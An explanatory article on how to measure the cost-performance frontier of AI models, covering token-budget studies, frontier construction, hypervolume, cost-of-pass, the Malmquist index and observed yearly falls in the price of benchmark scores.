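Models varied widely around these averages, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, so one problem was worth more than 8 points. There is reasonable evidence that larger budgets help on FrontierMath, but the exact figure of 11.7 deserves little weight.

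### Reach, reliability and efficiency

AISI also split the gains of newer models into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, to exclude single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency measures how many output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

AISI's estimates imply the following changes between the oldest and newest models on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty.

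| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short security tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

AISI concluded that reach and reliability contributed more to progress than efficiency did. Points can't be compared directly with percentages of tokens, so this conclusion rests mainly on how many benchmarks showed each kind of improvement. Reach improved on all six, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Even so, using 75% fewer tokens on security tasks is a large advance.

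Newer models may look less efficient than they are because they solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. AISI therefore repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the same four benchmarks, and Humanity's Last Exam still showed no clear change. FrontierMath had too few such tasks to repeat the analysis.

If newer models were only more efficient, their curves would keep the same shape and shift to lower costs, and the price of any one score would capture the improvement. Gains in reach appear mostly at high levels of spending. K is no more efficient than J, since the median cost of a success on the first three tasks is $3, $9 and $40 for both. K is better because it solves task 3 every time and can solve task 4. An evaluator with a $10 limit would find that both score 40% and report no progress, while one with a $100 limit would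 find K ahead by 20 points.

Real models show the same pattern on AISI's security tasks, where larger budgets lengthen the time horizons of newer models more than those of older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Comparing generations at one small budget can therefore underestimate both the newest model and the speed of progress. That comparison is still the right one for a firm that will never pay more than $10, because K is no improvement at that price.

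AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though their average curves were better.

### Retries and feedback

AISI let models submit several answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 42% of runs contained a right answer, but the first answer was right in only about 24% of runs. A user who takes the first answer gets accuracy closer to 24%.

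Retries are especially misleading when guessing is easy. A model that gets four tries at a question with four options can always find the right answer, so AISI removed the multiple-choice questions from the exam. Retries also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, it has a 9.6% chance of accepting at least one of ten independent wrong answers. AISI checked its grader for the exam against two stronger models and found one false acceptance in 2,186 wrong answers, too few to explain the gains.

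To measure the effect of feedback, AISI ran each task under two conditions. In one, the model learned whether its answer was right or what score it had earned, and in the other it got the same neutral reply to every answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

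Whether this feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can often run tests to see whether the code works, but someone who asks a medical question usually has no such check. Even AISI's condition without feedback assumes that someone can pick out the right answer afterwards.

A curve based on the first success also can't fall as spending rises, though real performance can. Li and colleagues made agents keep working until they had used a set budget, and found that some got questions wrong that they had got right with smaller budgets. Part of this was chance, because each budget was tested with fresh runs, but Li and colleagues say the growing history also interfered with the agents' reasoning. When AISI scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then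 made it worse. The final answer is the one to score if users will rely on it.

### One long run or many short ones

A budget can cover one long run or several shorter, independent ones. AISI compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by 6 points on TerminalBench and by 3 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs.

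These figures again assume that the best of the ten results is always chosen. Li and colleagues found that allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half. But agents that had to choose among their own attempts achieved only part of this gain, and using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting the models judge their own work.

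*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find a good split for tasks with a numerical score. Suppose one team keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first team wins with probability n/(n + m). Ten attempts therefore beat one with probability 10/11, which is equivalent to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

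Independent attempts therefore gain 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in spending. Liu and colleagues found that agents in a single long session often improved faster than this at first and more slowly later. Once improvement falls below that rate, it is better to spend the money on a fresh start. For Kimi K2.7 on a shape-packing problem, this happened at about 38 million tokens.

With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues present three as the number their rule predicted, but their formula rounds 100/38, or about 2.6, down to two. The experiment is good evidence that an intermediate number of sessions can beat both extremes, but weaker evidence that the rule finds the best number.

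### Flat curves that are not plateaus

A curve of success against tokens can go flat because the runs ended for some reason other than the token limit. Suppose a model uses 2 million tokens an hour and the evaluator stops every run after an hour. The curve will be flat from 2 million tokens onwards, even if the stated limit is 10 million. A reader could then mistake the time limit for a limit of the model's ability.

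AISI's own rules had a similar effect. AISI stopped a run when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. In the condition without feedback, this ended 94% of FrontierMath runs. Only 6% ran out of tokens, so raising the token limit alone could not have changed the rest. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens. An evaluator who finds a flat curve should count how many runs stopped for each reason before concluding that the model can do no more.

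The score at which a curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after little progress, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the attack.

A plateau may also come from the method rather than the model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that improve other AI models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, a gain that could be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that the agents refined their initial strategy instead of finding a better one. More of the same work wouldn't fix that, but a fresh start or different instructions might.

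### Unequal preparation

Wiedmann and colleagues varied the time limit, the size of the model and the information they gave the agent, which ranged from the task alone to a full recipe. Information had the largest effect. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A company that writes careful instructions for its own model but tests a rival's without them may therefore get a steeper curve for its own, even if the two models are equally capable.

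Safety rules can also distort a comparison. In the hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs and solved the other 11, scoring 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero. Those scores are right for a customer who would meet the same refusals, but they are almost useless for judging what the models could do without them. Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts lets readers assess the models both with and without refusals.

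AISI used the same simple agent program for every model in its study. This avoids deliberate favouritism and makes the comparison easier to interpret. However, a program that suits one model may hold another back, and more elaborate programs might have raised all the curves.

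## Drawing the frontier and measuring how far it moved

Once every system has a cost and a score, finding the frontier takes one sort and one pass through the list.

1. Sort the systems from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the higher score first.
2. Keep the first system.
3. Go down the list and keep each system that scores higher than every system before it.

From lowest to highest cost, this year's systems are E, A, C, B, D and F. E scores 55%, A and C score less, B scores 60%, D scores 55%, and F scores 75%. Only B and F score higher than every system before them, so the frontier is E, B and F. Two systems with the same cost and score don't dominate each other, so if one is on the frontier, both are. An evaluator who has measured a model at several budgets can enter each budget as a separate system.

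### Steps or straight lines

On a chart, this frontier is a staircase. Last year, the best score was 40% for any budget from $1 up to $5, 45% from $5 up to $10, and 60% from $10 upwards. *JIT-Agent* (2026), a paper on adapting an agent's program to its task, draws its frontier as a staircase and shades the area that the frontier systems dominate.

A buyer with many tasks can do better than the staircase by using two models. If last year's buyer had sent each task to B with a probability of 4/9 and to A otherwise, the averages would have been

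cost = 5/9 × $1 + 4/9 × $10 = $5

score = 5/9 × 40% + 4/9 × 60% = 48.9%.

C also costs $5 but scores only 45%, so this mixture dominates it even though no single model does. All mixtures of A and B lie on the straight line between them, and the highest such lines form the upper edge of the models' convex hull. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that once random choices are allowed, the achievable combinations of cost and error fill the convex hull of the original ones.

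Getting from the staircase to the hull requires calculating how many points each extra dollar buys between neighbours. On the hull, this return must fall as cost rises. The return rises from 5/4 = 1.25 points per dollar between A and C to 15/5 = 3 between C and B, so C drops out. This year it falls from 0.56 between E and B to 0.17 between B and F, so all three stay.

The lines are straight only when the cost axis is linear. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line from A to B passes through 54% at $5, but no mixture of the two can score that high at that cost.

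Kapoor and colleagues drew their frontier as a hull, which left out a real counterpart of C. One call to GPT-4 per HumanEval problem scored 89.6% and cost $1.93 for the whole test, and nothing cheaper scored as high. Their warming baseline scored 93.2% for $2.45. Their escalation baseline, which starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails, scored 85.0% for $0.27. A mixture of these two baselines costing the same $1.93 would score about 91.2%.

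Mixing is legitimate when a buyer has many similar tasks and cares only about average cost and average score. Over 900 tasks, the average cost of mixing A and B would usually be within 30 cents of $5 per task. Mixing isn't legitimate if $5 is a limit on every task, because the four tasks in nine that go to B would exceed it. It also doesn't suit a firm that has promised every customer the same quality.

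*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses random mixing, the crudest way to combine models, as a baseline for routers, which are programs that choose a model for each prompt. A router gets credit only if it beats the hull, which a good router can do by sending only the hard prompts to the expensive model. In the paper's tests, an ideal router that always chose the best model for each prompt came close to the highest possible performance at a low cost. It often chose models that were right only about half the time overall, because they were cheap and answered those prompts correctly.

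A buyer who puts a fixed value on each extra point never needs a model that is off the hull. C is better than A only if 5 points are worth more than $4, or $0.80 a point, and better than B only if 15 points are worth less than $5, or about $0.33 a point. No value per point meets both conditions.

*Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), a paper on assigning models to the roles in an agent's workflow, found that only 6 of the 15 frontier configurations on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, were best at any fixed value of money. Those six alone covered more than 99.9% of the frontier's hypervolume, the area it dominates. Yet one of the other nine was about 0.07 away from the nearest of the six, on axes scaled from 0 to 1. Leaving out such a point barely changes the total area but could matter a great deal to someone with a strict budget.

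Some researchers fit a smooth curve instead. *VL-RouterBench* (2025) uses

score = a × (1 − e^(−b × cost)) + c,

where a + c is the score the curve approaches as spending grows without limit. A curve of this form through E, B and F levels off at about 76%. Nobody in the example has tested anything above $100, so that ceiling comes from the choice of formula. The staircase makes no such prediction, and it is the safer default for recording what existed at a given date.

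### Movement at one budget or one score

The simplest measures of movement are the fixed-budget score, which compares two frontiers at one budget, and the fixed-score price, which compares them at one target score. Repeating these comparisons at several budgets or target scores shows how uneven the year's progress was.

| Budget per task | Best score last year | Best score this year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
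| $1 | 40% | 55% | up 15 points |
| $5 | 45% | 55% | up 10 points |
| $10 | 60% | 60% | none |
| $100 | 60% | 75% | up 15 points |

| Target score | Price last year | Price this year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 | $1 | none |
| 45% | $5 | $1 | down fivefold |
| 55% | $10 | $1 | down tenfold |
| 60% | $10 | $10 | none |
| 75% | no model | $100 | undefined |

The last row shows the main weakness of fixed-score prices. As METR notes, the price is finite only if the model can reach the score, so a price index that starts last year can't register the arrival of F. Prices on the staircase also jump between nearby scores: this year 60% costs $10 and 61% costs $100. The hull gives a more sensible price for scores between two models, because a buyer who can mix B and F gets 61% for an average of $16. On the hull, the price of 55% also falls less, from $7.75 to $1, because last year's buyers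 could have mixed A and B.

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tracked a hull over time, using questions from Chilean teachers' exams. At $0.10 per million input tokens, the best score rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% in November 2024 and 82% in June 2025. They also report that a model over 400 times cheaper than the April 2024 leader could "almost" match it. That model scored 73.5% and the old leader 76%, so the comparison doesn't strictly hold the score fixed. The model they name that did beat 76% was 150 times cheaper than the old leader. Accepting a slightly lower score can therefore make the reported fall in price much larger.

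The record cost rose tenfold in the example, but nobody was worse off, since B's 60% was still available for $10. If F had cost $5, the record cost would have halved and the advance would have been far greater. The measure helps show who can afford the best system, but a rise or fall in it doesn't show whether the frontier improved.

### The area a frontier dominates

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation needed to compare whole frontiers long before anyone plotted language models on one. Their programs search for designs that trade off several goals, and return a set of them instead of a single best one. Zitzler and Thiele proposed measuring the "size of the space covered" by the set, which is now called its hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) describes it as one of the most widely used measures of its kind.

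The area needs an outer boundary, which the analyst sets by choosing a reference point. Here that point is a score of 0% and a cost of $1,000. On a log₁₀ cost axis, $1 is at 0, $10 is at 1 and $1,000 is at 3. The area then splits into vertical strips, with a new strip wherever the best score changes:

last year: 0.699 × 40 + 0.301 × 45 + 2 × 60 = 161.5

this year: 1 × 55 + 1 × 60 + 1 × 75 = 190.

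The area grew by 28.5, or 18%. Dividing each area by the width of 3 gives the best available score averaged over budgets from $1 to $1,000, with every tenfold range counting equally. This average rose from 53.8% to 63.3%. For three axes, Guerreiro and colleagues describe the same method with slices, which multiplies the area of each slice by its thickness and adds up the volumes.

*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2013) describes hypervolume as the only common measure that always gives a higher value to a set that dominates another. Any improvement inside the boundary therefore raises the hypervolume, though this property doesn't determine by how much.

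| Cost limit | Lowest score counted | Area last year | Area this year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 101.5 | 115 | 13% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 161.5 | 190 | 18% |
| $10,000 | 0% | 221.5 | 265 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 41.5 | 70 | 69% |

With a cost limit of $100, F lies on the boundary and adds nothing, so all the growth comes from E. Each further tenfold rise in the limit adds 60 to last year's area and 75 to this year's, which moves the growth rate towards 25%. Raising the minimum score to 40% leaves the gain at 28.5 but removes most of last year's area, so the percentage growth rises. Reporting the gain instead of the percentage avoids this effect, but the gain still depends on the cost limit.

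The measured gain also depends on the cost scale. F accounts for just over half of the gain on a logarithmic axis up to $1,000, but for 99% of it on a linear axis, where the range from $100 to $1,000 takes up nine-tenths of the width. Hu and colleagues' summary measure, the average height of the hull over a range of dollar costs, is also weighted toward higher costs. In the example, the average over the range from $1 to $100 rises from 59.1% to 66.6%, and most of the rise comes from mixtures that include F.

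When neither of two frontiers dominates the other, the reference point can determine which one scores higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set leads 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails 48 to 49 with another. This can easily happen when comparing two companies, but not when comparing two years if every old model stays on sale at its old price, because the later frontier is then at least as good everywhere.

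*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which compares methods for spotting failures early, puts its reference point at the worst possible result on both axes so that values stay comparable across methods. This works for a score, which can't go below zero, but not for cost, which has no maximum. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sets its reference point beyond the worst value on a baseline frontier, by a tenth of that frontier's range. Recalculating this point from each year's models on the logarithmic axis would put the cost limit at about $13 last year and $158 this year. Friedrich and colleagues warn that areas measured from a moving reference point are very hard to compare. An analyst should therefore use the same limit for all years, such as the most that any likely buyer would pay, and show how the result changes with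 a different limit.

### The expected cost of a correct answer

A buyer who can recognise a correct answer may keep trying until one arrives. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure what this costs. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, the buyer needs 1/R attempts on average, so

cost-of-pass = C / R.

For A this is $1/0.40 = $2.50, and for E it is $1/0.55 = $1.82. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest value among all available models, and on these averages it fell by 27% over the year.

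However, cost-of-pass calculated from average scores is just the inverse of score per dollar, so it also ranks D above F. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately, choosing the cheapest model for each, and then averaging across problems.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and each model solves the same ones every time, including every task that a lower-scoring model solves. Last year, the cheapest correct answer cost $1 on 40 tasks, $5 on 5 and $10 on 15, and no model could solve the other 40. This year, it costs $1 on 55 tasks, $10 on 5 and $100 on 15, and 25 remain unsolved. F now counts because it is the cheapest way to solve 15 of the tasks.

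Unsolved tasks have an infinite cost-of-pass, which would make the average infinite too, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert as a fallback. If the expert costs $200 per task, the average falls from $82.15 to $66.05, or by 20%. If the expert costs $50, it falls from $22.15 to $21.05, or by 5%, because hiring the expert is then cheaper than paying $100 for F. The fallback's price affects the result much as the cost limit affects hypervolume.

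In Erol and colleagues' tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, the cheapest model depended heavily on the task. A small Llama model cost about 1/400 as much as o1 for adding two-digit numbers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with a human fallback, a correct answer cost an average of $15.33 using the same small model and $2.03 using o3-mini.

The formula assumes that repeated attempts will eventually solve a task. In the example, E never solves 45 of the tasks, so a buyer who kept retrying one of them would pay forever. The estimate is also unreliable when successes are rare. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts, and an evaluator who stopped there would record an infinite cost.

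### Putting a price on the score

Another way to combine the axes is to state what a correct answer is worth. METR defines an expenditure-adjusted score as the score that, if it were free, would be as good for the buyer as the best available combination of score and cost. If every solved task has the same value, this is the highest result among the available models of

score in points − 100 × cost / value of a solved task.

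| Value of a solved task | Best model last year | Best model this year | Adjusted score last year | Adjusted score this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | A | E | 30% | 45% |
| $100 | B | E | 50% | 54% |
| $1,000 | B | F | 59% | 65% |

The buyer in the middle row should switch from B to E, which lowers the raw score by five points but saves $9 per task. Losing five points costs the buyer $5 on average, so the switch is worth $4 per task. A fixed-budget score at $10 would have shown no progress for this buyer, and a record of the scores the buyer got would have shown a decline.

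The adjusted score makes its assumption about money explicit, which is a good reason to prefer it to a ratio. Prucs and colleagues tracked progress with accuracy divided by the logarithm of the number of operations, but changing the unit in which operations are counted can reverse this ratio's ranking of two models, which it shouldn't. A model that scores 60% with 10¹⁵ operations per query has a ratio of 60/15 = 4.0, lower than the 72/17 = 4.2 of a model that scores 72% with 10¹⁷. If operations are counted in trillions, the exponents become 3 and 5, and the first model has the higher ratio, 20 to 14.4.

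A fixed value per solved task doesn't suit every use. A buyer who needs a long chain of steps to succeed would need a value per task that rises with reliability.

### Telling leaders from followers

The measures so far cover only the best systems on sale, not the firms behind them. Economists who study productivity have long separated the two. In 1957, Farrell defined an efficient producer as one that can't reduce any input without losing output. Data envelopment analysis applies this idea by building the frontier from the best observed producers and measuring how far each of the others is from it.

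In the AI example, a model's efficiency can be defined as the lowest price of any model that scores at least as high, divided by the model's own price. Last year, the cheapest model scoring at least D's 55% was B at $10, so D, at $12, had an efficiency of 10/12, or 83%. This year E scores 55% for $1, which moves the frontier and lowers D's efficiency to 1/12, or 8%, even though D hasn't changed.

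The Malmquist index combines a producer's change in efficiency with the movement of the frontier:

Malmquist index = (efficiency this year / efficiency last year) × frontier shift.

At 55%, the frontier shift is $10/$1 = 10. D's efficiency fell to a tenth of its old value, so its index is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which correctly indicates no change. If D's maker had cut its price to $4, its efficiency would have been 1/4, or 0.3 times last year's, and the index would have been 0.3 × 10 = 3. D would have cost a third as much as before but fallen further behind the frontier, and a chart of its prices alone would have shown only the improvement.

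If the score changes too, the frontier may have shifted by different amounts at the old and new scores. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the index measures the change against each year's frontier and takes the geometric mean of the two results. Suppose D's maker had raised its score to 60% and kept the price at $12. This would be no improvement by last year's frontier, where 55% and 60% both cost $10. It would be a tenfold improvement by this year's, where the old score costs $1 and the new one costs $10. The geometric mean, √(1 × 10) ≈ 3.2, is a reasonable compromise, but no buyer in either year would have seen a gain of exactly that size.

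*Evaluation methods and empirical research on coastal environmental performance* (2024) applies the same split to Chinese harbour cities, separating how much cities caught up with the best performers from how much the best possible performance shifted. Governments could similarly ask whether AI companies or open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) are catching up with the frontier. Those that improve only as fast as the frontier are not closing the gap.

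The index doesn't handle real breakthroughs well. It can't measure F, because last year's frontier had no price for a score of 75%. The results also depend on which systems are included in the frontier. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) describes a version that uses data from every period so far, so the frontier never moves backward. This version suits a history of what was technically possible. A history of what people could buy should exclude models once companies withdraw them. If B left the market this year, the best score for $10 would fall from 60% to 55%.

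### Lucky scores, missing models and changing prices

The scores in the example are exact, but real scores contain error, and a frontier is especially sensitive to it because it is made up of the best scores. Suppose ten models would each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, at about 67.5%. With 100 equally good models, it would be about 72%. Going from ten models to 100 would therefore raise the top score by almost five points on average, even if no model were better than before. The bias is smaller if all the models are tested on the same tasks, because an easy set then raises every score together.

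Selective reporting adds to the problem. Kapoor and colleagues ran coding agents five times each and found that many published scores were higher than the scores from all five reruns. A fair single run would beat all five others only one time in six. In some cases, the published scores of the simple baselines were lower than those from all five reruns, which made the new agents look even better.

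Small errors can also decide which systems are on the frontier. In the same tests, LDB with GPT-4 scored 93.3% for $6.36 and warming scored 93.2% for $2.45. The strict rule keeps LDB on the frontier because of a sixth of one problem. Requiring a statistically significant difference on both axes before one system counts as dominating another doesn't solve this, because dominance becomes rarer and more systems stay on the frontier.

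Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate a high quantile of scores at each level of training compute instead of the maximum. Unlike the maximum, a quantile doesn't keep rising merely because more models are tested. They fitted the boundary to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six tasks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended share, while the boundary for mathematics kept advancing. A quantile is a poor measure of what the best system can do, because it treats an exceptional model as an outlier.

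Missing models bias the frontier in the other direction. If an analyst had left B out of last year's data and added it this year, the best score for $10 would seem to have risen from 45% to 60%, although nothing had changed at that price. Analysts therefore need to date each system by when people could first use it, not when someone tested it. For open-weight models, the missing entry may be a cheaper host. Lelièvre and colleagues used the host they judged most reliable, because others may run compressed versions that score differently. Their frontier may therefore overstate the lowest price.

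Prices also change after release, so the analyst needs the price on each date. If B's price fell from $10 to $6 this year, applying the new price to last year's data would make the fall in the price of scoring 55% look sixfold instead of tenfold. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the numbers of input and output tokens so that readers can recalculate costs later. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses the prices of 24 September 2025 and lets users change them. It also reports that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. The old token counts and scores then don't apply to the new model, and the analyst has to test it again.

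### An uncertainty band

An analyst can estimate how much a result depends on the choice of tasks by resampling them, a method known as the bootstrap.

1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each system, and enter the score and the cost.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every system's average score and cost on the drawn tasks, then rebuild both years' frontiers and the measure of movement.
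4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the band.

Every system must be scored on the same draw of tasks. If E solves all the tasks that A solves and 15 more, a shared draw gives a band of about 8 to 22 points for E's lead. Separate draws would give about 1 to 29, because one model would often get easier tasks. Under the same assumption about which tasks each model solves, the hypervolume gain of 28.5 has a band of about 20 to 37. A hundred tasks are therefore enough to show that the frontier moved, but not to tell a large movement from a moderate one.

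The price of reaching a fixed score is less stable. E scores exactly 55%, so in almost half of the draws it falls below 55%, and the price of reaching that score jumps from $1 to $10 or more. An uncertainty band for such a price should be reported with the prices of neighbouring scores, which show whether the result depends on one model that barely passes.

If the evaluator ran each task several times, the procedure should also resample the runs. This may matter little when there are many tasks and the answers are short. Lelièvre and colleagues repeated their 899 questions 20 times with eight models, and the standard deviation of a model's score was at most 0.43 points. By comparison, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 1.4 points for a model that scores 75%.

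The bootstrap measures spread but doesn't remove the winners' bias, because the luckiest system again comes out ahead in each draw. To remove it, the analyst can choose the frontier systems on one half of the tasks and score them on the other half. The ten equal models from the earlier example would then score 60% on average, whichever of them won the first half. The result is noisier, because selection and scoring each use only half the tasks.

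## How fast AI performance has become cheaper

In the invented example, the price of a 55% score fell tenfold in a year while the cost of running the record holder rose tenfold. Real models show both trends. The best evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on models sold between April 2024 and November 2025. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition (they used practice versions), and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults.

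### Prices at a fixed score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes what hosts charge for them. Gundlach and colleagues got its old price lists from the Internet Archive and used the lowest price for each model. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's records, then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. When a model's price changed, they added a new data point, so their 138 points for GPQA-Diamond come from 93 models.

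They then removed models that an earlier one had dominated and fitted the formula

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date.

β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same. On GPQA-Diamond it was about −0.73 in base-10 logarithms, and 10^0.73 is about 5.3, so the price of a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year.

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall with dominated models included |
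|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The SWE-bench interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%, so those 13 data points don't establish that prices fell. The intervals for the other two benchmarks contain only price falls, but they overlap, so it is unclear whether prices fell faster for mathematics than for science questions.

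Removing dominated models biases the sample somewhat toward improvement, because a new model that is neither better nor cheaper drops out. Gundlach and colleagues also left out price rises, which makes the estimated fall in prices faster. Most of these rises occurred when cheap hosts stopped offering old models, but buyers who relied on those hosts did pay more. The true intervals are probably wider than the reported ones, because they counted several prices of one model as separate evidence.

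### Why the record became more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The best models became larger and wrote much longer reasoning. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

Both trends can hold if, for example, the price of reaching any given score falls to a fifth each year, and each year's new record costs 50 times as much as the previous record does by then.

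| Score | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| 75% | not available | $100 | $20 |
| 85% | not available | not available | $1,000 |

Suppose every score gets five times cheaper each year after it becomes available, but each year's record costs 50 times as much as the previous year's record does by then. The cost of the record then rises tenfold a year (50/5 = 10), from $10 to $100 to $1,000. If real prices at a fixed score fall about fivefold a year and the cost of the record rises 3-fold to 18-fold, this year's record costs 15 to 90 times as much as last year's record does now.

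### Faster falls at higher scores

A single yearly rate hides how much the fall in price varies by score. Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA-Diamond results into score bands and followed the cheapest models in each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that companies may have found more ways to cut the cost of capable models, for instance through distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

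Part of the difference may come from timing. Models reached the highest band last, so its trend covers the shortest period. The first model to reach a new score has also rarely been optimised for cost. If a price falls to a third of its starting value in four months and then stops falling, the rate measured over those four months is still 27-fold a year. The rate of 31 is therefore a poor guide to prices several years from now.

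Prices dropped suddenly in the 40% to 60% band, so a straight line fitted them badly. Open-weight models showed no such drop, which led Gundlach and colleagues to suspect that competition had forced companies to cut their margins.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Prices of open-weight models can also be used to separate the effect of lower margins from that of better technology. Anyone with suitable chips can host these models, so hosts can't charge much more than their costs for long. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress and attribute any faster fall elsewhere to competition. To account for cheaper chips, they divide the open-weight rate by 1.43, based on an estimate that hardware costs fall by 30% a year (1/0.7 = 1.43), and attribute the rest to algorithms.

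| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Cheaper chips | Competition | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.43 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 1.43 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The three factors in each row multiply to give the total. The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but each has a wide interval, about 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The estimates for competition are even weaker because the intervals for the open-weight and overall rates overlap.

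"Algorithms" here means whatever remains after the other two divisions, including better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and any fall in the hosts' margins. The figure depends heavily on removing dominated models. With all 72 open-weight data points for GPQA-Diamond included, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed fall in chip costs. This is probably because many developers were pursuing goals other than a cheap GPQA score, such as speed or skill at other tasks, and not because algorithms got worse. An algorithmic gain of about threefold a year is plausible for the best open-weight models, but it doesn't describe the typical one.

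### How much GPQA progress came from spending more

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much scores would have risen at a constant price. They fitted the yearly gain in score twice, first with the date alone and then with the price added:

logit(score) = α + β_t × date + β_p × log(price).

If adding the price shrinks β_t, part of the apparent progress went along with higher spending.

| Benchmark | Models | Data points | Yearly gain, logits | Yearly gain at constant price |
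|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | undominated | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA-Diamond | all | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIME | undominated | 42 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AIME | record-setting | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | undominated | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The paper's claim that about half of GPQA progress is associated with higher prices is based on the top row. In one year, a score of 50% would rise to 79% with a gain of 1.30 logits and to 66% with a gain of 0.68 logits.

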